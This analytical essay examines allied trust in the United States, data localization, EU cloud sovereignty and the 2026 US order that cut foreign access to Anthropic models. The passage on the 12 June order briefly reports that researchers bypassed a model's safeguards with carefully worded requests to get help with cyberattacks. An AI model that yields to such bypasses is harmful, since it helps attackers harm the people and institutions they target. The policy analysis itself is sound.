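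This last finding is the most relevant to an AI-enabled lead. A bitter disagreement over a war left politicians' trust in security cooperation intact, but spying damaged it, presumably because spying misuses the partnership itself, as hacking would. Pesu and Sinkkonen argue that Europeans hedged so little in Trump's first term partly because they mistrusted the president more than the American state. The steady decline in trust complicates that explanation, since German politicians had been losing faith in the state for years before he ran.

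Brugger's method has limits, most of which he points out. It measures what politicians say about American trustworthiness, not whether they take risks based on it. It also ignores how often they raise the subject, so a few speakers can dominate the result in a year with few statements. In 2011 there were so few usable statements that the Left Party, whose members routinely add a line about American untrustworthiness to foreign policy speeches, distorted the result. The data end in 2014, so they can't show whether the damage to politicians' trust lasted. The polls suggest that the damage to public trust did not.

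### What an experiment could add

Polls and speeches can't isolate the effect of spying, because other things happened in the same months. An experiment could do so by telling a random half of respondents that an ally had hacked their government and telling the rest nothing. *The Politics of Alliance Cohesion* (Kiratli 2025) reports a similar experiment on a related question, how Americans want to treat allies that don't cooperate.

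In a December 2024 survey, 1,502 Americans were each shown five invented cases. In each case, an ally had done one of five things, such as spending too little on defence, refusing to send troops or buying Russian and Chinese weapons. The ally's form of government, its military strength, whether it had a treaty with Washington, and the American response varied at random. Respondents rated the American response from 0 to 10.

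Respondents' approval of doing nothing scored 4.77. Cutting military support raised approval by 1.62 points, the most of any measure, followed closely by economic penalties. Public criticism added 1.24 points and ending the alliance only 1.05. Respondents were also less willing to punish democracies, and approval for breaking with a democratic ally was 0.56 points lower than for breaking with an authoritarian one. A treaty made no significant difference to which punishments they approved.

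The experiment is only an analogy, since none of the five acts is spying and the respondents were citizens of the strongest ally, judging weaker ones. Germans judging an American intrusion would have no military support to withdraw. Two of the results might still carry over. Respondents preferred a penalty that hurt the ally but kept the alliance, which is close to what Germany did at Bad Aibling. They were also more lenient towards democracies, but this would help Washington only as long as its allies' citizens see the United States as a democracy, and some now doubt that it protects democracy.

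### Trust in the United States in 2025 and 2026

Trust among allied publics is now far lower than it was after Snowden's leaks. The January 2026 DeutschlandTrend poll questioned 1,323 voters days after American forces seized Venezuela's president (DW, *Germany*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Most Germans now view US as unreliable* reports that 15 percent called the United States trustworthy, against 78 percent for France and 74 percent for Britain. In November, Lippert (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly See Strains in U.S.-Germany Ties as Germans Remain Pessimistic* that 77 percent of Germans thought relations with Washington were bad.

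Other allies have moved the same way. In February, RBC-Ukraine's *Trust fading* (2026) summarised a Politico poll in which more people in Germany, France, Britain and Canada called the United States an unreliable ally than a reliable one. A May survey of Canadians in Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Transatlantic Tilt* (2026) found weakening confidence in the United States and more interest in Europe as a security partner. BSt Europe's *European Trust in the U.S. Falls as Skepticism Toward China Persists* (2026) reports that 58 percent of respondents across the EU mistrusted the United States in March and 73 percent wanted the Union to go its own way, up from 63 percent in 2024.

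The wording of survey questions matters greatly, since people may regard a country as indispensable without wanting to call it a friend. DW's *Only 1 in 10 Europeans see US as an ally* (2026) reports that 11 percent of Europeans considered the United States an ally in June. But in October, BSt Europe's *Unequal Trust, Shared Interests* (2026) found that it was still the ally Europeans valued most, though by a much smaller margin than in 2024.

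Spying explains little of this decline. DW's *'Threat to world peace'* (2026) attributes the decline mainly to Trump and his policies on tariffs, Ukraine and Greenland, and says a friendlier president could restore trust, as Obama did after Bush. Osna.fm's *Germany's Trust in the U.S. Falls 28 Points as Europeans Step Up* reports that 60 percent of Germans supported close cooperation with the United States after the NSA affair, compared with 34 percent in February 2026. In the February poll, 55 percent said Germany still depended on American military protection.

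The evidence on trust in American technology is thinner. In October, Bitkom's *Midterms* (2026) reported that 59 percent of German companies doubted the reliability of the United States. It also found German companies highly dependent on others for digital technology. Bitkom is the digital industry's own association, and its figure measures firms' trust in the country, not whether they think American software is safe to run. Still, the two findings suggest that many firms rely on a country they no longer trust.

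### How far opinion moves intelligence services

Intelligence services work out of public view, and Germany's kept cooperating with the United States in 2013 as public trust in Washington fell. In July, the country's foreign and domestic services were using XKeyscore, an NSA program for searching intercepted communications, according to the Warsaw research centre OSW (2013). In November, with trust at 35 percent, an agreement on closer cooperation between the services was still in preparation, as Riecke noted in *Neue Impulse durch den NSA-Skandal* (2013). No cut in sharing is known from that month, and the cut at Bad Aibling came a year and a half later, after a different scandal.

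Opinion has more effect on what politicians do in public, such as the no-spy announcement before the 2013 election. Politicians also avoid appearing close to an unpopular ally. In July 2014 Stephen Szabo, one of five experts the think tank Carnegie Europe asked about spying on allies, said that nobody in Germany wanted to be seen as close to America or to defend almost any American policy. A government in that position can keep exchanging secrets, but it will find it harder to host an ally's new listening post or AI servers, which need money, land or a law.

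Public distrust may matter more now than in 2013 because intelligence services have begun to share some of that distrust. The Dutch chiefs who said in 2025 that they were holding back intelligence gave reasons that many European voters would recognise. That doesn't show that voters influenced them, since both groups were watching the same American government and the chiefs also dealt with it privately.

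Roderick Parkes, another of Dempsey's experts, defended American spying on Germany. He argued that Germany was becoming a more capable and therefore less predictable ally, so Washington had good reason to find out what Berlin was thinking. By that logic, if European governments go their own way, as 73 percent of their citizens want, an ally with a lead in hacking will have more reason to read their files.

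## Data localization and what it can protect

European governments that want to rely less on Washington often start with *data localization*, a legal requirement to store or process data inside a country or region. The mildest laws require only a local copy, which police or regulators can inspect, and let companies send the original anywhere. Others require companies to do all storage and processing locally, and the strictest also forbid them to send the data abroad. Some governments now care about ownership as well. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, calls rules that put personal data on local servers run by local companies "data localization squared" and observes that enforcing them requires immunity from foreign jurisdiction.

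Data localization rules affect which country's courts can demand the data and which cables it crosses. An ally with an AI-enabled lead in hacking does not need a court order or access to those cables if it can break into the servers where the data is stored.

### Laws that followed the Snowden leaks

In July 2014 the legal site Lawfare published a study of data localization by Jonah Force Hill. Introducing it in *Jonah Force Hill*, Wittes (2014) wrote that governments in Brazil, Germany and elsewhere had discussed forcing companies to keep citizens' data at home, that the idea frightened American technology companies, and that nobody had studied it rigorously. Hill counted anger at the NSA and the protection of domestic companies among the motives for these proposals.

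Brazil came close to passing such a law. In the autumn of 2013 Dilma Rousseff's government added a clause to the Marco Civil da Internet, a bill on internet users' rights that Congress had been considering since 2011. The clause would have let the president order large internet companies, by decree, to keep Brazilians' data in Brazil. The companies objected, as did some of the activists who supported the rest of the bill, and the government dropped the clause in March 2014 to get the bill through the lower house. The version Rousseff signed in April instead applies Brazilian law to data that companies collect in Brazil, wherever they keep it.

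In Germany the push came from Deutsche Telekom, which the state partly owns. In August 2013 it joined another German firm to launch "E-Mail made in Germany", which encrypted messages between their servers and stored them in the country. In October it proposed that internet providers keep traffic between German users inside Germany. A later version covered the Schengen area, the passport-free zone that Britain had not joined, so the plan would have kept European traffic away from GCHQ's cables. Merkel spoke in favour of a European network in February 2014, the US Trade Representative objected that April, and no law followed.

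Keeping traffic in Germany would have protected it less than Deutsche Telekom's customers might have thought. Between 2004 and 2008, the BND tapped a Deutsche Telekom hub in Frankfurt and passed some of what it collected to the NSA. A country's own intelligence service can still intercept messages that never leave the country and share them with its allies.

In July 2014, Russia passed a law requiring companies to store Russians' personal data in Russia. JURIST's *Data Localization Laws* (2017) calls its scope "truly comprehensive". The law took effect in September 2015, and regulators blocked LinkedIn in November 2016 for not complying. Russian security services already had standing access to the networks of Russian telephone and internet companies, so the law made citizens' data easier for them to read, as well as harder for the United States to read.

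The dates and contents of these measures show fairly well which ones the leaks caused. Brazil had been spied on, and it drafted its clause after the leaks to put its data under its own law. Vietnam signed a decree in July 2013, about six weeks after the first Snowden stories, that required some websites to keep a server in the country for officials to inspect, but it had been drafting the decree since 2012. Russia's law is a less clear case. It came after the leaks, but at home it mainly helps the state's own surveillance, so foreign spying looks mostly like a pretext. Some localization has nothing to do with the NSA. Australia, a member of the Five Eyes, passed an act in 2012 that restricts sending certain health records abroad, according to JURIST.

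Chander and Lê (2015), in *Data Nationalism*, argued that data localization was harmful across the board. They accepted that worries about surveillance were legitimate but thought that the laws improved neither privacy nor security, and they warned that a government that combines censorship with localization gains "total control". Their argument fits Russia and Vietnam much better than Brazil, where an elected government with a genuine grievance made the proposal, which then failed in an ordinary legislative bargain. In these cases, at least, the measures that became law were those that served domestic control, not those that the leaks really prompted.

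The number of data localization laws has kept growing. *The nature, evolution and potential implications of data localisation measures*, an OECD paper (Del Giovane, Ferencz and Lopez-Gonzalez, 2023), counted 100 measures in 40 countries by early 2023. More than two-thirds required local storage and banned sending the data abroad. The count does not show why governments passed them. CSIS's *The Real National Security Concerns over Data Localization* reports that Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa all had mandates or were introducing them. None of the five belongs to NATO or the Five Eyes, which is one reason not to treat the global total as a measure of mistrust among allies.

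### The European route through the courts

European Union law lets companies send personal data freely to a country outside the Union only if the European Commission has decided that the country protects it adequately. In 2013 the leaks prompted Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, to complain to Ireland's data protection regulator that Facebook's Irish subsidiary was sending his data to the United States, where the NSA could get at it. His case reached the Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, which in October 2015 struck down the Safe Harbour arrangement that had covered such transfers since 2000 (*Schrems I*). The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of people's communications violates the essence of the right to privacy.

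The replacement, Privacy Shield, lasted four years. In July 2020 the court struck it down too (*Schrems II*), because programmes such as Section 702 went beyond what was strictly necessary and Europeans had no independent body to complain to. The court left in place the standard contracts that many companies use for transfers, but told companies to stop sending data wherever local law would make the contract's promises worthless. CSIS thought this might lead to "hard localization" if Brussels and Washington could not settle the dispute. Chander (2020) argued in *Is Data Localization a Solution for Schrems II?* that it would not be, because keeping data in Europe does not end American surveillance of it.

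The two sides settled on the Data Privacy Framework in July 2023. It rests on Biden's 2022 executive order on surveillance and on a new Data Protection Review Court, which hears foreigners' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, arguing that the review court lacked independence and that American agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) reports that the General Court upheld the Commission's decision approving the framework on 3 September 2025. The court assessed American safeguards as they stood in 2023 and did not consider later changes in Washington.

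*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that Latombe's appeal was still pending at the Court of Justice on 19 November 2026, when more than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework. Schrems was drafting his own challenge, which builds on *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court let the president remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the EU's data protection board asked the European Commission in July to review the arrangement. Louisa Klingvall, a European Commission official, answered that the ruling concerned the commercial side more than government access to data. She is probably right about the ruling, but the review court is part of the executive branch and rests on an order that a president can rewrite.

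If Latombe or Schrems wins, allied governments will be hardly any safer from hacking. Their cases concern companies that send personal data abroad. If the NSA broke into a ministry's server in Berlin, there would be no company transfer for a European court to forbid. The stolen files might also contain no personal data, as with a draft negotiating position. A win would hurt Europeans too, since thousands of European organisations rely on American cloud providers, according to The Hague Insider's *Could a US Supreme Court ruling bring down the EU-US Data Privacy* (2026).

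The lawsuits have still made Washington negotiate new limits on surveillance after each defeat in court, which Merkel's diplomats did not achieve. American companies pressed for a settlement because they wanted the data to keep flowing. This suggests that allies gain more by bargaining with market access than by appealing to friendship, although the protection they have won this way covers individuals, not ministries.

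### Cloud sovereignty in 2025 and 2026

European officials have since shifted their focus from where data is stored to the nationality of the company that holds it. In October 2025 the European Commission began scoring bidders on sovereignty in its own cloud tender, worth up to €180 million. On 3 June 2026 it proposed a law for the whole public sector. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) cites as one reason that three non-EU companies control over 70 percent of the European cloud market and must obey foreign laws that can compel access to data. It also lists espionage, sabotage and political coercion among the risks.

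The proposal sets four levels of assurance. According to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), almost any provider selling to the public sector would have to meet level 1, and national risk assessments would determine which activities need a higher level.

| Level | Who may control the provider | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU; no foreign law that makes the provider report unexploited flaws to its government |
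| 2 | Anyone, with safeguards | Staff in the EU too; measures that stop foreign access to data, foreign sanctions and interruptions; audits of foreign source code |
| 3 | The EU, or a country that the Commission has approved | Level 2 demands, plus EU citizens as staff |
| 4 | The EU only | Highest security certificate; no foreign control over how the software develops |

The rule on flaws bears directly on hacking. Since 2021, China has required companies to report software flaws to its government within 48 hours, which gives its intelligence services a chance to use them before anyone installs a fix. The United States has no equivalent general duty, so American providers should be able to meet the condition. But the rule covers only reporting that a law or practice requires. An American company could still tell the NSA about a flaw voluntarily, and the agency can find flaws itself, more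 easily with a better model. The rule would do little to ease the strain that arises when a leading ally keeps flaws to itself.

The audits at level 2 could help more. A provider must keep a full list of its software components and block remote features that could tamper with the service. With that list, the provider can check within minutes whether a newly published flaw affects it. Crypto AG's customers had no comparable right to inspect what they were buying. Even with audits, however, a skilled supplier can hide a weakness.

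In *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Open Future, 2026), Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion predict that the law would mostly preserve the status quo. About 70 percent of public activities would stay at level 1, and level 2 allows "sovereign" clouds that run on American companies' technology. Their criticism is persuasive because the Commission itself writes that the special cloud versions American providers sell do not remove exposure to foreign law or the risk of disruption. Warso and Irion also object that the proposal omits hardware. That gap would matter if an ally's model found a flaw in a processor or network card that every provider uses.

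American influence could also return at level 3. One condition for approving a foreign country is an adequacy decision on data protection, so the outcome of Latombe's appeal may affect whether American companies can qualify.

CCIA, a trade association whose members include large American cloud companies, thinks the proposal goes too far, according to Peters (2026) in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*. Supporters in the European Parliament openly want the act to help Europe's technology industry grow as well as give Europe more control, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). The act was still a proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and both the Parliament and the member states can change it.

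### Forecasts and costs

In August 2013 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, estimated that the leaks could cost American cloud companies between $21.5 billion and $35 billion in foreign revenue over three years. The research firm Forrester then estimated that the industry could lose up to $180 billion by 2016.

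American companies instead took more of the European market, where ministries and companies objected to American surveillance but still bought American cloud services. By the Commission's figures, European providers' share fell from 29 percent in 2017 to 15 percent in 2022 and has stayed there. Amazon's worldwide cloud revenue rose from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016, the period the forecasts covered. These figures do not quite refute the forecasts, which estimated losses against what American firms would otherwise have earned, and nobody can observe that. The Commission's series also starts only after the forecast period. But any customers who left were too few to keep European providers from losing market share.

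The Commission now hopes to reverse this. Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share* gives the target as 30 percent by 2035, roughly the share European providers had in 2017.

Estimates of localization's costs are large, but they come from models and interested parties. ITIF (2021) calculated that each one-point increase in the restrictiveness of a country's data rules, as measured by ITIF's index, reduces trade by 7 percent and productivity by 2.9 percent over five years, while raising prices by 1.5 percent. OECD/WTO's *Economic Implications of Data Regulation* (2025) estimated that world output would fall by about 5 percent if every country blocked data from leaving. No government proposes that, and the report presents its scenarios as hypothetical. It also found that abolishing all data rules would reduce output, because people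 would trust online services less.

The harms that matter for hacking are smaller and more specific. Companies in payments, cloud computing and air travel told Del Giovane and colleagues that localization raised their costs, made fraud and cyberattacks harder to deal with, and left them less able to absorb shocks. A bank that cannot combine records from several countries may miss a pattern of theft that only shows up across borders. Security teams also look for intruders by searching for patterns in combined records. The companies would like fewer rules, so they have reason to stress the harm, but the mechanism is plausible.

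### Legal protection and technical protection

Data localization protects best against foreign court orders, but only if the company holding the data is local too. In 2013 American prosecutors served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft fought it for more than four years, until Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires American providers to hand over data they control, wherever they store it. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without France's consent.

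Companies have tried to offer a compromise. Chander lists encryption, local storage and *data trustees*, which are local firms that control access to a foreign company's cloud. Microsoft tried a trustee in Germany from 2016, with a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary controlling access to the data centres, but stopped accepting new customers in 2018. The German version cost more than the ordinary one and lacked some of its features, and few customers thought the extra protection was worth it.

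| Measure | Foreign legal order | Interception on cables | Intrusion | Cut-off of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local storage, American company | Little help | Some help | No help | Little help |
| Local storage, local company | Strong help if it has no American business | Some help | None by itself; worse if it patches slowly | Strong help, unless it relies on American software |
| Encryption with keys that the customer holds | Strong help | Strong help | Little help once an intruder is in the user's machine | No help |

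Local storage can even remove a legal safeguard. A court approves the NSA's procedures under Section 702, but the agency generally acts under presidential orders, without a court, when it breaks into computers abroad to spy on foreigners. A ministry that moves its data home from an American provider therefore gives up the protection of judges, company lawyers and published statistics. The only remaining limits are the agency's own rules and its hacking skill, and a lead in AI mainly increases that skill.

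A big provider usually installs fixes faster and watches its network better, but one mistake there can expose many governments at once. The Exchange flaws of 2021 affected mail servers that organisations ran themselves, but not Microsoft's own cloud version. In 2023, however, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read cloud mailboxes at about 22 organisations, including the American commerce secretary's. An American review board concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

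### A ministry moves its mail

Suppose a European trade ministry keeps its email with an American cloud company, in a data centre in the country's capital. An American agency wants the minister's messages before a round of talks. It serves an order on the company's headquarters, probably with a ban on telling the ministry. The company may contest the order, but if it loses, an engineer copies the mailbox. The ministry doesn't notice, because the company runs the machines.

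The ministry then moves its mail to a national provider with no staff, property or subsidiary in the United States. The American agency no longer has anyone to serve with an order. It could ask the ministry's government for help under a legal assistance treaty, but the request would go to the minister's own colleagues. The move protects the mail almost completely from such orders.

Now suppose the agency turns to hackers with a leading AI model. Assume the mail software needs 20 urgent fixes a year, and the model can build a working attack 12 hours after each fix comes out, as quickly as in the fastest Firefox run described earlier. If the American company installs every fix within 24 hours, attackers have half a day each time, or 10 days a year. If the national provider takes a week, they have six and a half days each time, or 130 days a year. Moving to the national provider closes the legal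 route but gives hackers 13 times as long to attack.

These figures are invented, and an open flaw does not guarantee a successful intrusion. But they show how much depends on the speed of updates, which the ministry can specify in its contract. A national provider that installed every fix within 12 hours would leave no such window. Neither provider is safe from flaws that the leader has found and kept secret, and if both run the same American mail program, the same zero-day works against both. The European Parliamentary Research Service cites a study for the Parliament's industry committee that found that American firms dominate almost every major layer of software, so many "national" clouds will share flaws with the American ones.

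The move may still discourage the agency. The ministry has almost no chance of discovering a secret order to a cooperative company. It has some chance of detecting an intrusion, however good the AI model, and a better one if it keeps and searches its own logs, which is easier when the provider answers to it. In the earlier model of restraint, this raises the probability of detection from near zero to a level that might matter. An ally that would readily use a court order may hesitate to break into a friendly ministry. I expect this to hold for an ordinary trade dispute but not when the stakes are high, though no public case tests it.

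### Control and continuity of service

The best argument for localization is that a government that depends on a foreign provider can lose the service, even if nobody ever reads its data. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after Washington imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft has said that it never stopped serving the court itself. Level 2 of the Commission's proposal addresses this risk by requiring providers under foreign control to show that foreign sanctions and embargoes cannot interrupt their service.

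Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that a leading American AI model was suspended nine days after the Commission presented its package, and says the suspension did more for data sovereignty than any official paper could have. A ministry that relied on such a model to find intruders would lose part of its defence overnight if the model were suspended. Storing data locally would not prevent this, because the model would still be American, but an open-weight model run by a local provider would at least keep working.

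Control also helps with defence. A government can vet a national provider's staff, inspect its logs, and order it to disconnect a server at any hour. With a large foreign company, it can usually see only what the contract allows. Using this control well requires skilled staff, and a small country may not have enough of them to both run a cloud and monitor it.

Governments can also have reason to store data abroad so that they can keep working if their own data centres are destroyed. Ukrainian law had required the government to keep certain data in the country. Parliament changed this in February 2022, about a week before Russia's full-scale invasion, and ministries copied their records to foreign clouds, many of them American. Russian missiles hit a government data centre soon afterwards. Because the danger to Ukraine's data came from Russian weapons, an ally's cloud was the safest place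 available. Another country on Russia's border could reasonably make the same choice, even if it suspected that the ally could read the files.

Australia has combined the two approaches. In 2024 it hired Amazon to build a cloud for its top-secret intelligence, at a cost of at least A$2 billion. Keeping the data centres in Australia gives the government physical control and some say over who works there, but Amazon is still subject to American law, and the software comes from the country most likely to lead in hacking. Australia evidently thinks the risk is worth taking. That decision is easier for a government that already shares most of its signals intelligence with Washington than it would be for France or Germany.

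## How allies responded to restricted access to American AI models in 2026

Claude Fable 5, an American AI model, went offline nine days after the European Commission proposed its cloud law. On 12 June 2026 Washington barred all foreigners from using it and a related model, Mythos 5, both made by Anthropic. The order lasted 18 days. It restricted who could use the models, and nobody has shown that Washington used either model against an ally. But a state that withholds the best hacking model from its partners while its own agencies use it gives itself a lead in hacking by government order. The partners' responses are therefore the closest evidence yet of how they might treat a hacking lead that comes from AI.

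### Anthropic decides who gets in

Anthropic itself set the first limits on access. According to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, the company gave Mythos Preview on 7 April to the 11 founding partners of Project Glasswing, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations, most of them American. Anthropic also gave $4 million to non-profit groups that secure open-source software.

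Allied governments benefited from the software fixes even though few of them could use the model. When Microsoft patches Windows, a ministry in Madrid gets the patch too. But the ministry could not use the model to check software that only Spain uses, such as a tax system, and no American company had a reason to check it. Just Security expects many organisations outside the programme to move to cloud services run by the few companies inside it, which would increase the reliance on American providers that the European Commission wants to reduce.

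European allies questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. They could not expect much help from Washington. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March, and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, although several were getting around this to test the model's defensive uses. Within weeks of Anthropic limiting access to the model, the administration reportedly resisted the company's plan to admit another 70 organisations.

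Anthropic expanded the programme anyway, widening access in early June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the European Union also negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with stronger safeguards against misuse. Allies were therefore improving their access just before the ban by dealing with Anthropic.

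### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department cited national security in its directive to Anthropic and did not publish the text. Anthropic said the directive required it to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, wherever they lived. DW reported that this included the company's own foreign employees. American export law has long treated releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a Canadian engineer in San Francisco could count as a foreign customer. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so it chose to switch both models off the same day for everyone, including Americans.

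That second decision may have shortened the ban, because American companies lost the models along with everyone else. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. A company that checks users' nationality could obey a similar order in the future by cutting off only foreigners, and far fewer Americans would then have a reason to object. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need such checks.

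The directive did not exempt citizens of the other Five Eyes countries. It treated British and Chinese citizens alike, in effect applying the intelligence marking "NOFORN" (not releasable to foreign nationals) to a commercial product. The Commerce Department is not an intelligence agency, and it may simply have acted in haste. If so, the habits of a signals-intelligence partnership do not bind other parts of the U.S. government, including the one that controlled the models.

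The order responded to a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Researchers had shown that carefully worded requests could bypass them and might let the model help with cyberattacks. Anthropic later reported that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company stood to benefit from that finding, but if the finding is right, the ban kept allied defenders from using the two models and did little to hinder attackers.

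Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. Digital Policy Alert dates the end of the directive to 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved users. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He also set conditions, including that Anthropic proactively look for and address security problems. Public accounts mention no role for any ally in the settlement between Washington and Anthropic. ENISA's agreement with Anthropic, then only weeks old, had not protected the agency from the directive.

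From 26 to 30 June, selected American organisations could use Mythos 5 and foreigners could not. The direct harm to allied defences was probably still small. The directive covered only two models, and a ministry whose software needs 20 urgent fixes a year, the rate assumed in the earlier email example, would have expected to need about one in the whole 18 days. The greater harm was that allies now knew Washington could cut them off at once. The events of 2026 show dependence on the leader more clearly than any other strain, and it appeared without any spying.

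### What allied leaders said

Allied politicians complained within days. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) collects their reactions up to 17 June. It is a machine translation of a Korean report, so its quotations may not be exact. Sébastien Lecornu, the French prime minister, said on 16 June that France needed its own AI tools and could not rely only on the goodwill of certain partners. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the episode showed how vulnerable a country becomes when it depends too heavily on particular models. The British and Belgian governments also expressed concern.

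Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, said the restriction showed that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. In France, where a presidential campaign was under way, the centrist candidate Gabriel Attal said an AI war had begun, and his far-left rival Jean-Luc Mélenchon promised not to let the country become an American digital colony. Candidates gain from sounding alarmed, so these statements are better evidence of what they think French voters want to hear than of what France would do.

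The reactions only partly fit Snyder's theory, which predicts that the allies who depend most on the leader complain least. France, which has its own nuclear weapons and guards its independence, objected more forcefully than any other government. But Britain and Canada, two of Washington's closest intelligence partners, also objected in public, which allies have rarely done after discovering American spying. The ban was easier to complain about than spying because everyone could see it, it hurt companies that could lobby their own ministers, and objecting to it did not require a government to admit that it had been spied on.

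Carney's complaint was also restrained. He spoke of over-reliance on particular models and, in Kim's account, did not accuse Washington of bad faith. The German Marshall Fund called allied reactions mixed and noted that critics said the ban weakened the collective defence it was supposed to protect.

### What governments bought and proposed

Some governments did more than talk, but most of what they did had begun before the ban.

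| Measure | Date in 2026 | Kind | Link to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| French government adopts a model based on technology from Mistral, a French AI company | Announced 16 June | Procurement | Lecornu cited the events of recent days |
| France's domestic intelligence agency replaces the American company Palantir with ChapsVision, a French one | Announced in June | Contract | Weak, since the ban did not affect Palantir |
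| Germany's domestic intelligence agency also replaces Palantir | By July | Contract | Weak, for the same reason |
| European Commission's cloud proposal | 3 June | Draft law | None, since it came first |
| European Commission's action plan on cybersecurity and AI | July | Policy plan | Plausible |

An intelligence agency does not choose a new data analysis supplier in four days, so the ban can explain when Lecornu announced the ChapsVision decision but is unlikely to be why the agency made it. The Mistral decision is more likely to have been a response to the ban, although officials had probably been considering a French supplier for some time and the ban gave them an argument for choosing one.

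These purchases also do not replace what the ban took away. Mistral made none of the models that came close to the American leaders in the hacking tests described earlier. A ministry can use a French model to draft letters and summarise files without any risk that Washington will switch it off, but a French security team that wants to find flaws as fast as the best attackers still needs an American or Chinese model. The German Marshall Fund expects Europe to split its purchases along similar lines, increasingly using home-grown systems for national security data while businesses continue to use American technology.

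Budgets are even harder to connect to the ban. The German Marshall Fund points to extra money for technology in the EU's next long-term budget, but the Commission proposed that budget in July 2025, before the ban.

The Commission's July plan, the clearest sign of what officials wanted, aims to improve Europe's ability to evaluate advanced models and to set up structured ways to get secure access to them. Brussels responded to losing American models partly by seeking more reliable access to similar ones. Germany did much the same after the report on Merkel's phone.

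Before the ban, Just Security wrote that allies could try to build leading models of their own, hedge between American and Chinese ones, or make deals with the United States. French ministers talked about building models, but allies made more progress on deals. Hedging happened mostly without governments. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the restrictions helped AI developers elsewhere, especially in Asia, and that Chinese models could do most of what Fable 5 does. Joelle Pineau, chief AI scientist at the Canadian company Cohere, also reported strong interest from abroad, though Cohere competes with Anthropic and has a commercial reason to say so.

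Allies have some leverage to seek a better deal. The German Marshall Fund notes that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea supply parts of the chip industry on which American AI depends, and argues that no American export regime for AI will work without them. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access before they become public. At the G7 summit in Évian in mid-June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI asked for an American-led coalition with agreed rules on access. Nothing public suggests that any ally threatened to withhold chip equipment during the 18 days, and such a threat would have hurt the ally's own exporters. This leverage works slowly, so it suits treaty negotiations better than a three-week dispute.

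There was no clear sign that Britain or Canada had lost bargaining power, because nothing in June showed that Washington needed their intelligence any less. But the ban showed that their intelligence did not get them better treatment when a different department was deciding about a different good.

### Uneven access after June

ENISA reached an agreement in early June but did not gain access until September, after months of talks. The ban accounts for 18 days of the delay. Caution at Anthropic, the EU's own procedures and American pressure could each explain the rest, but public accounts do not show which of them did.

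Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, with relaxed safeguards. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI, the British institute, for testing before release, while giving access to similar American bodies. It was the first time Anthropic had excluded AISI, and it raised fears that American developers were becoming protectionist.

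By that account, the company made the choice itself. But three months earlier Washington had switched off Anthropic's two best models over a security worry, so the company had good reason to guess what officials would prefer and do it without being asked. An ally can't easily tell a free commercial decision from one meant to please the government, and its remedy depends on which it is. It can bargain with a company as a customer or a regulator, as the EU did for ENISA. With a government it has to use diplomacy, which achieved nothing visible in June.

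AISI soon regained access. In December it published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which covers tests on a version of Mythos 5.2 from before that model's release on 9 November. AISI's exclusion therefore seems to have lasted for one model, or about two months. During that time American testers, but not British ones, could learn what Mythos 5.1 would do to a network. Allies use such testing to find out how large the leader's advantage is. Most have no testing institute of their own and rely on what AISI and its American counterpart choose to publish.

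The two cases also show that close intelligence ties alone did not determine who got access. ENISA, which serves 27 countries outside the Five Eyes, gained access just as AISI, the testing body of America's closest partner, was shut out. ENISA wanted to use a model for defence, while AISI wanted to examine one before launch, but a Five Eyes government could not count on priority for both.

### The Five Eyes warning

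Ten days into the ban, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published a joint call to action, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. They urged business leaders to expose fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can log in to critical systems, and prepare for breaches. They called their partnership "deep and transparent" and did not mention the ban.

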